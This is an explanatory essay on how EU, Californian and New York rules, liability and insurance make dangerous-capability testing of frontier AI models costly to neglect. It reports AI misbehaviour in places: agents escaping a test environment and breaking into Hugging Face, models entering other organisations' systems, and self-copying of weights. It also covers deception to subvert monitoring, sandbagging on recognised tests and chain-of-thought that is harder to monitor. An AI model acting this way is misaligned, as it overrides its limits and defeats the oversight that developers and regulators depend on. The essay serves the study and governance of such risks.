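# How regulation, liability and insurance turn dangerous-capability testing into a paid obligation

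## What does it mean for a risk to be priced, and who paid for testing before the law required it?

A dangerous-capability test assesses whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack, or could cause such harm itself. By 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, were committing to these tests. For the next two years they decided for themselves whether to test a given model, how thoroughly to test it and how much to spend. The European Union's AI Act began to bind them in August 2025, and American state laws followed. Courts, insurers and government buyers can also make it expensive to neglect testing.

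A risk is *priced* when neglecting it costs the developer money, through a fine, a damages claim, an insurance term or a lost sale. Even a serious, well-documented risk can be unpriced. Financial pressure to test does little unless the tests are informative, and tests vary a good deal in how informative they are.

### What a test involves

Most tests check whether a model can help with hacking or with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides the tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

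In an automated assessment, the model answers fixed questions or works through fixed tasks. For example, PhD-level virologists wrote the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test to measure practical laboratory know-how. Developers can rerun an assessment like this on every new model and compare the scores. But real misuse involves weeks of trial, error and follow-up questions, and a fixed set of questions captures little of that.

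In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. A biologist might ask the model to plan an experiment or to tell promising ideas from poor ones, then judge how much the answers would have helped an attacker. The result depends on who the specialists are and what resources they have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, relied on qualitative judgement in their red-teaming, with no control group, no randomisation and no statistical threshold set in advance.

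In a human uplift trial, researchers give some people the model and leave a control group with ordinary internet search, then compare how the two groups do at the same task. The difference is the model's *uplift*, meaning what it adds to the help anyone can already find.

In biology, the choice of test method can greatly change how much AI models appear to help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet; the other half also had models from Anthropic, Google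 DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

That is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about later ones. Still, a developer that can choose its test method has some control over what it finds. One that had run only the computer exercise would have had cause for alarm, while one that had run only the laboratory trial could have reported no significant difference.

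Hacking is easier to test directly because the target is software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two common set-ups. The institute first gave Anthropic's model capture-the-flag exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden flag. The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then ran the model against "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model captured the network in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

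The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so a tester that pays for fewer tokens will measure less dangerous capability.

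Better funding would not solve every problem with testing. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Testing, safeguarding and auditing

A test makes nobody safer until someone acts on the results, usually by adding a misuse safeguard: training the model to refuse, running classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, checking who holds an account, or restricting access. Models with the same capability can therefore carry very different risks, depending on their safeguards. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, notes that a highly capable model need not be high-risk and that a model behind the frontier may still have dangerous tendencies.

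Auditing concerns the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation*, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from *verification*, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit, as the paper defines it, combines the two and relies on access to non-public information. Suppose a test finds that a model can coach a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the developer announces a classifier to block such coaching. An external evaluator could attack the model to see whether the classifier works. An independent auditor would ask whether the classifier was running on release day, who approved it, and whether the company omitted an unfavourable result from its report.

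These activities have separate costs, and a rule can require one without requiring the others. A developer could comply with a rule that requires only testing, find something alarming, and still release the model with weak safeguards.

### The voluntary years, 2023 to mid-2025

Many leading companies made a first round of safety commitments in July 2023, including model evaluation and red-teaming, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, according to *Published company policies*, an index kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. In such a document, now usually called a safety framework, a company promises that if a test finds that a model has crossed a stated threshold, it will apply stated safeguards or hold the model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier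 AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed frameworks by the time of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to assess severe risks before deployment, define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below that level. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, called the commitments voluntary and set no penalty. It let each company set its own thresholds and allowed approaches to "evolve" so long as the company explained itself in public. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six signatories that had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

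The published frameworks varied in precision and coverage. Microsoft's, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates a model "high" for CBRN if it gives "a meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a novel threat, with no figure for what counts as meaningful. Zhang compared twelve companies' assumptions about attackers. Magic, a small developer, described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all, which leaves an outsider with little to check a test against. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), found that no company's framework dealt fully with all four of the risks that the EU's code was about to require companies to address. Meta's left out loss of control, where people can no longer reliably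 direct or stop a system.

Governments offered a second check on developers' systems. Four large developers agreed at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to open their systems to testing before release. Six months later, three of them had not yet given the UK institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access later improved, and Brundage and colleagues report that the UK institute and its American counterpart found problems that developers fixed before release.

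Before the law required testing, developers paid for their own tests, taxpayers paid for the government institutes' tests, and private evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A developer that stopped testing or cooperating with outside testers risked embarrassment but no statutory fine.

### Why a developer may spend too little

The developer pays the full cost of testing, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose that a round of testing and the safeguards it leads to cost $5 million and lower the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $100 million, far more than the work costs. But if the developer would bear only 3% of the damage, its own expected saving is $3 million, so it does better to skip the work. In general, if the work costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by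 *d*, and the developer bears a share *s* of that harm, society gains when *dH* exceeds *c*, but the developer gains only when *sdH* exceeds *c*.

Competition widens the gap. Careful testing takes time, and customers may go to a rival in the meantime. Those lost sales hurt the developer, but for society they are mostly a transfer from one firm to another, so the developer gives them far more weight than it should. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They add that a careless firm can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower expense, and that buyers cannot tell the two firms apart.

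Even an unregulated developer has some reason to pay for testing. Finding a fault before release can prevent a costly incident, and business customers like to see evidence of care. A bad enough accident could also set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But much of that damage would fall on competitors, so it gives any single firm less reason to be careful than the total damage would suggest.

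### Five ways to attach money to neglect

A *statutory duty* orders the developer to do the work, as the EU's Act does for the most capable models, and so puts the cost of compliance on its books. Taken alone, a duty is only as expensive as the developer's conscience makes it. A *fine* adds a loss for breach. It can arrive before anyone comes to harm, but a regulator has to notice the breach and choose to act, and the legislature has to have set the maximum high enough to matter. (Papadatos doubts that the EU's ceiling, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if that is higher, will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn.)

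A *damages claim*, by contrast, arises only after harm. The developer owes nothing until somebody suffers harm, sues and shows that the developer is liable, but the sum can grow with the damage, which raises *s* as defined above. The prospect of such claims may also make a record of careful testing worth having, since it helps a defendant show that it took reasonable care.

An *insurance term* turns a possible future claim into a present cost. The insurer can charge more to a developer that tests badly, or require tests as a condition of cover. It can also write an AI exclusion, a clause that removes losses caused by AI from the policy. The developer then bears those losses, and no insurer has a reason to inspect anything. A *purchase condition* is the simplest of the five because the buyer just refuses to sign a contract without a test. Its force depends on how much the buyer spends and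 whether other buyers ask for the same.

### A test for whether a risk is priced

Four questions separate a priced risk from one that people merely worry about:

- Is the risk named?
- Is there a duty to assess it?
- Can an outsider check the work?
- Does a material loss follow from neglect?

A loss is material here if, after discounting for the chance that the developer escapes it, it is still large enough to be comparable to what the developer saves by neglect. A "no" to any question weakens the rest. A developer can assess every risk on the list and still miss one that nobody has named, and a poor test earns the same credit as a good one if no outsider can check it. The Seoul commitments did reasonably well on the second question, since signatories promised to assess severe risks. But they left most of the naming to each company, asked for outside checks only "as appropriate", and entirely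 failed the fourth question, on material loss.

Steam boilers are a clearer example. Nineteenth-century factory owners knew that boilers exploded. According to the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB), many assumed that theirs would, and that they would lose a worker or two. Owners generally had no duty to address the risk, faced no inspector, and lost less than the full harm an explosion caused. In 1855, engineers and mill owners in Manchester set up an inspection association. It did not insure against explosions, and *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* suggests that this may have prompted the founding, in 1859, of the first company to combine inspection with insurance.

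HSB brought the combination to the United States in 1866. Its founders reasoned that cover would give owners an incentive to accept inspection and would guarantee the inspection's quality, since an insurer that overlooks a cracked plate pays for the damage. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* describes a case from 1869 in which a boiler sheet ruptured in Providence, the company's inspector went at once, and the company paid for the repair. For an insured owner, the answer to all four questions was now yes. The duty came from a contract, and the loss was more expensive cover or no cover at all.

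An owner could still decline to insure. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) relates that inspection remained haphazard until March 1905, when an explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and strengthened the case for boiler laws. The engineers' society conceived its boiler code in 1911, and regular inspection is now a legal requirement. Where the law forbids an owner to fire a boiler without a valid certificate, the fourth answer no longer depends on insurance, because an owner who skips the inspection loses the use of the plant.

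Boiler insurers had data that AI insurers lack. Well over a hundred boilers exploded each year, so HSB could learn which ones failed and charge accordingly. Brundage and colleagues describe the worst risks from frontier models as novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. Some insurers have responded to these risks by excluding AI-related harm altogether.

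## What must a developer test under the EU AI Act and its code of practice?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires every company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to test it, but the Act states this duty in only a few lines. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains nearly all the specific rules on which risks to assess, how good the tests must be and when outsiders must run them.

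### What Article 55 requires, and of whom

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists four duties. A developer must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. None of these duties sets a pass mark or names a type of weapon.

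The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but if the argument fails, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

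Foreign companies have the same duties as European ones, and an open-source licence does not exempt them. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission also considers some unreleased models covered, if the company uses them in processes essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to models still being tested, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

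The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### Who signed the code, and what the others must show

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta had publicly refused to sign, arguing that the code would hold back new products and that Europe was taking the wrong course on AI (Euronews, 2025), but the Act still applies to it.

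The chapter that requires dangerous-capability tests covers only models with systemic risk, so a company without such a model can sign the whole code without having to run any.

A developer that does not sign the code must show compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means", and must argue why they are adequate. It also forgoes the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). That certainty is limited, because under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, but that promise covered only the first year and has expired.

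The remaining benefit of signing the code is mostly that compliance is easier to argue. A signatory can point to a measure and show that it followed it, whereas Meta, which did not sign, would first have to persuade the Commission that its own method was good enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, thinks the AI Office's first letters show that it expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office uses the code to judge even companies that rejected it.

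### The four risks that every signatory assesses

Signatories must always assess four risks, whatever they think of their own model:

- *CBRN*: the model enables a CBRN attack or accident, for example by making it significantly easier for a malicious person to design or acquire a weapon.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
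- *Loss of control*: people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Harmful manipulation*: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition. The examples they must consider include damage to critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The developer decides which of these other risks count as systemic for its model, but it must always treat the four main risks as systemic. This requirement matters most for loss of control, which Meta's framework had left out.

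Loss of control also calls for a different sort of test from weapons and hacking, where the main question is what a person could do with the model's help. A developer has to examine the model's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capabilities. The chapter names misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible origins of the risk. A test of capability alone would not show whether a model tends to evade oversight, because a model might be able to and never try, or might try and fail.

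### Before and during training

Under the chapter's central procedure, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and compares the results with tiers that it set in advance. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It may proceed only once it judges the risks acceptable, and it must explain that judgement to the AI Office.

Suppose a Californian signatory plans to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sell access to it in Europe. Its first expense is staff time, because it has to notify the Commission and then approve a safety framework within four weeks of notifying it and at least two weeks before release. For each of the four risks, the framework must set out tiers of severity and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.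 The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, so it should have the tiers at least a week before the model goes on sale.

The company also needs people whose job is to manage the risk. One way to meet the chapter's rules on responsibility involves putting risk assessment under an executive who does not also run research or product development. For a large company, that may mean paying one more senior executive and a team under them.

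Testing starts while the model is in training. The developer runs lighter checks, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points it has chosen and justified, such as each time training uses a certain amount of additional computing power. These checks take computing time and engineers' attention, but they need not meet the stricter standards for the full assessment.

Security is a separate cost that also begins before release. The developer must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its parameters elsewhere. The developer therefore pays for encryption, access controls, background checks and attempts to break into its own systems. It is exempt from these security requirements only if a more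 capable model is already free to download.

### The full assessment

Before release, the developer must complete the full risk assessment loop at least once. It writes scenarios for each risk, such as a novice using the model to produce a virus, and gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, for example from scientific literature and expert interviews. It then runs evaluations, models how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities or a word such as "moderate".

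The evaluations must meet three scientific standards: *internal validity* (the result is accurate in the test setting), *external validity* (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere) and *reproducibility* (other researchers can obtain the same result). Testers must also draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly.

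Much of the expense comes from the resources testers must have. They need relevant expertise, which a doctorate or three years' work in the field can demonstrate, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to fix faults that would lower the scores, and enough time. The chapter describes 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

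These rules partly address some weaknesses of the years when testing was voluntary. For example, a token limit cut short the UK institute's hacking test of Claude Mythos Preview. A signatory must now pay for "sufficiently long" runs, but the rules don't say how long that is. The chapter lists large samples and adequate statistical power as possible evidence of validity, so a developer can rely on other evidence. It can also choose among question sets, red-teaming, human uplift trials and other methods, and this choice has led to very different conclusions about biological risk.

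Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the chapter defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice, and must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A developer therefore cannot simply choose the cheapest method. As the science improves, signatories have to do more and will probably have to spend more. But to fault a developer's method, the AI Office would have to show that the method fell behind a standard on which researchers may disagree.

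### When outsiders must test the model

Qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer, must test the model for each systemic risk, and the developer must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, maintain sound information security and promise to protect commercial secrets. No clause expressly specifies who pays their fees, though the developer will presumably have to, since it must appoint them. The chapter's definition of independence rules out financial dependence on the developer, so an evaluator that relies on one large customer for its income could have trouble qualifying.

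One of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside testing for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, have no known difference that would materially raise the risk, and present no materially different scenario for harm. The reference can be a model that has completed the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, provided that the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception helps a company that releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A company at the frontier will rarely qualify, because it usually markets its new model as better than earlier ones.

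The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking. The developer must have started its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. If the Californian company ran such a call and then gave the evaluators 20 business days, it would need eight weeks before release. Both figures are examples rather than minimums, but eight weeks would be a large part of the schedule for a company that planned to release a model every few months. The exception also relies heavily on the company's honesty, since the company runs the search and decides who is qualified.

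ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. The explicit rule is in the code of practice, but her remark suggests that the Commission would expect something comparable from a company that did not sign it.

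The chapter requires external assurance that signatories followed their own procedures, but only "as appropriate". This is much weaker than a standing duty to hire an independent auditor.

### Comparing, mitigating and repeating

The developer then compares the results with risk tiers that it defines itself. For the four main risks, these tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case testers missed something, users get round the safeguards or the model later becomes more capable.

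Suppose the Californian model can coach a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, and this puts it in a risk tier that is unacceptable under the framework without further safeguards. The company may not go ahead as planned, but it can hold the model back, limit access to vetted customers, or train a classifier to block the dangerous exchanges. If it chooses the classifier, it must pay to build it and to run it on users' traffic for as long as the model is on sale. It must also pay testers to attack the classifier, because a safeguard counts only if it is robust enough against people trying to defeat it.

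The developer then repeats the process. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still holds, so the second round costs less than the first. It may lose more in sales during the delay than it spends on testing.

Once the company judges the risks acceptable, it writes its model report. The report must justify that judgement and state the conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results that bear on the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and available reports from outside evaluators. The samples help the AI Office check whether a test was as demanding as the company claims, and the office can ask for more.

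The developer decides whether to release the model and does not need a licence from the AI Office. It must send the Office its report by the day of release. If the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a short interim version by then and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office therefore might not see the full evidence until after customers have started using the model.

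### After release

The expense continues while the model is on the market. The developer must monitor how people use the model and, if it is among the company's most capable, generally update the report every six months. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Giving outsiders access to a model with few safeguards requires security work of its own. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's rules and, except in unusual cases, may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

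If the model contributes to a serious incident, the developer has to send the AI Office a first report by a fixed deadline:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
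| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company must update its report on an unresolved incident every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadline for the initial report runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so no deadline applies to an incident that nobody notices.

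### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026 the Commission largely depended on developers' cooperation. The privacy association IAPP reported that the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability worried officials, but a spokesperson could say only that the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its powers began. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. It can then require corrective measures, restrict a model's availability or impose a fine.

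The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints.

Its first formal letters went out on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets. One, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models, which Virkkunen did not name. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores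 such a request risks a fine only if the Commission issues another and the company ignores that too.

The Commission already had specific incidents to ask about. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Officials said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Anthropic's review also shows how long a company can take to notice an incident it has to report.

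Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that on 9 October Virkkunen convened the panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission on these models. News of information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed five days later. The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen's account of these requests closely matches the August letters, so the news may have been about those letters rather than new requests.

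The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that her officials were studying the replies. She said that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

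The November questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) takes this from an article by Maximilian Henning of the news outlet Rapporteur. Developers can monitor a model partly by reading its *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. If that text becomes less legible, they lose one way to notice that a model is pursuing something it should not. The code already gives such a change as an example of what signatories should tell the AI Office in a model report, so they may have had to disclose it without being asked.

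In an open letter that Uuk also describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power. As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not gone beyond questions. Virkkunen had said in November that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations were possible.

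## What do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them, but let the developers choose which tests to run. By contrast, the EU's code of practice sets out which risks a company must assess and what resources its testers need. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

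### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so a Californian company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to test it before selling it in Europe, but SB 53 would not cover that model.

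A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to these companies. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblowers' rights, but the penalty section applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model, fail to report a serious incident and face no fine under SB 53.

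The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
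- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes loss of control, as the EU's code does, but it is narrower on hacking. If a criminal gang took advice from a model and then broke into a hospital network itself, the attack would not fit the second item, because people directed it. The definition also omits harmful manipulation, one of the EU's four compulsory risks.

SB 53's definition also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model. This test resembles the comparison in a human uplift trial. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government too, and does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

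### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statute). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them, applying safeguards, and using third parties to check both. It must also cover the security of unreleased models and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

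The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, so a company can withdraw a promise it finds too expensive, as long as it publicly explains why.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer has to give little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can contain all of this, so a company that already published one may have had little to add.

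Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Signatories of the EU code, by contrast, send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

### What the state learns in private

Under SB 53, a company that keeps a model for its own staff has not "deployed" it, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. To cover this gap, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

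Frontier developers of any size must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
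- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Many alarming events would fall outside this list. A developer would not have to report an intrusion like the one OpenAI's agents carried out against Hugging Face in July 2026 if it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage, unless the agents had also deceived the developer to escape its controls. Even then, lawyers could argue over whether the test was "designed to elicit" the deception. The EU code is broader here, since it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not anyone is hurt.

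### False statements and whistleblowers

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a large developer that breaks its framework in good faith still breaks the law.

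SB 53 requires no independent audit, so the state would have trouble finding out that a company had skipped a promised test. The most likely source would be the company's own staff. A frontier developer may not stop a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, and may not retaliate. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

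These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Does SB 53 require any particular test?

The statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" testing and then to follow that description. It does not specify a test method, a minimum level of effort, or a score above which the developer must hold a model back.

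Suppose one company promises that outside biologists will run a four-week human uplift trial on every new model, while a second promises to assess biological risk "by appropriate methods". The first company breaks the law if it cuts a trial to three weeks. The second could ask its model 50 multiple-choice questions and have a good argument that it complied, so it would face much less legal risk despite doing much worse testing.

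SB 53 seems to require some testing or other assessment. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it penalises a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, so a company whose framework contained no assessment would probably be in breach. But the law gives a court little basis for deciding how much assessment is required or how good it must be. In its opening findings, the legislature states that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but no later section makes this a legal duty.

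The bill's history supports the narrow reading. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version would have required large developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators replaced this with the looser wording about approaches and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

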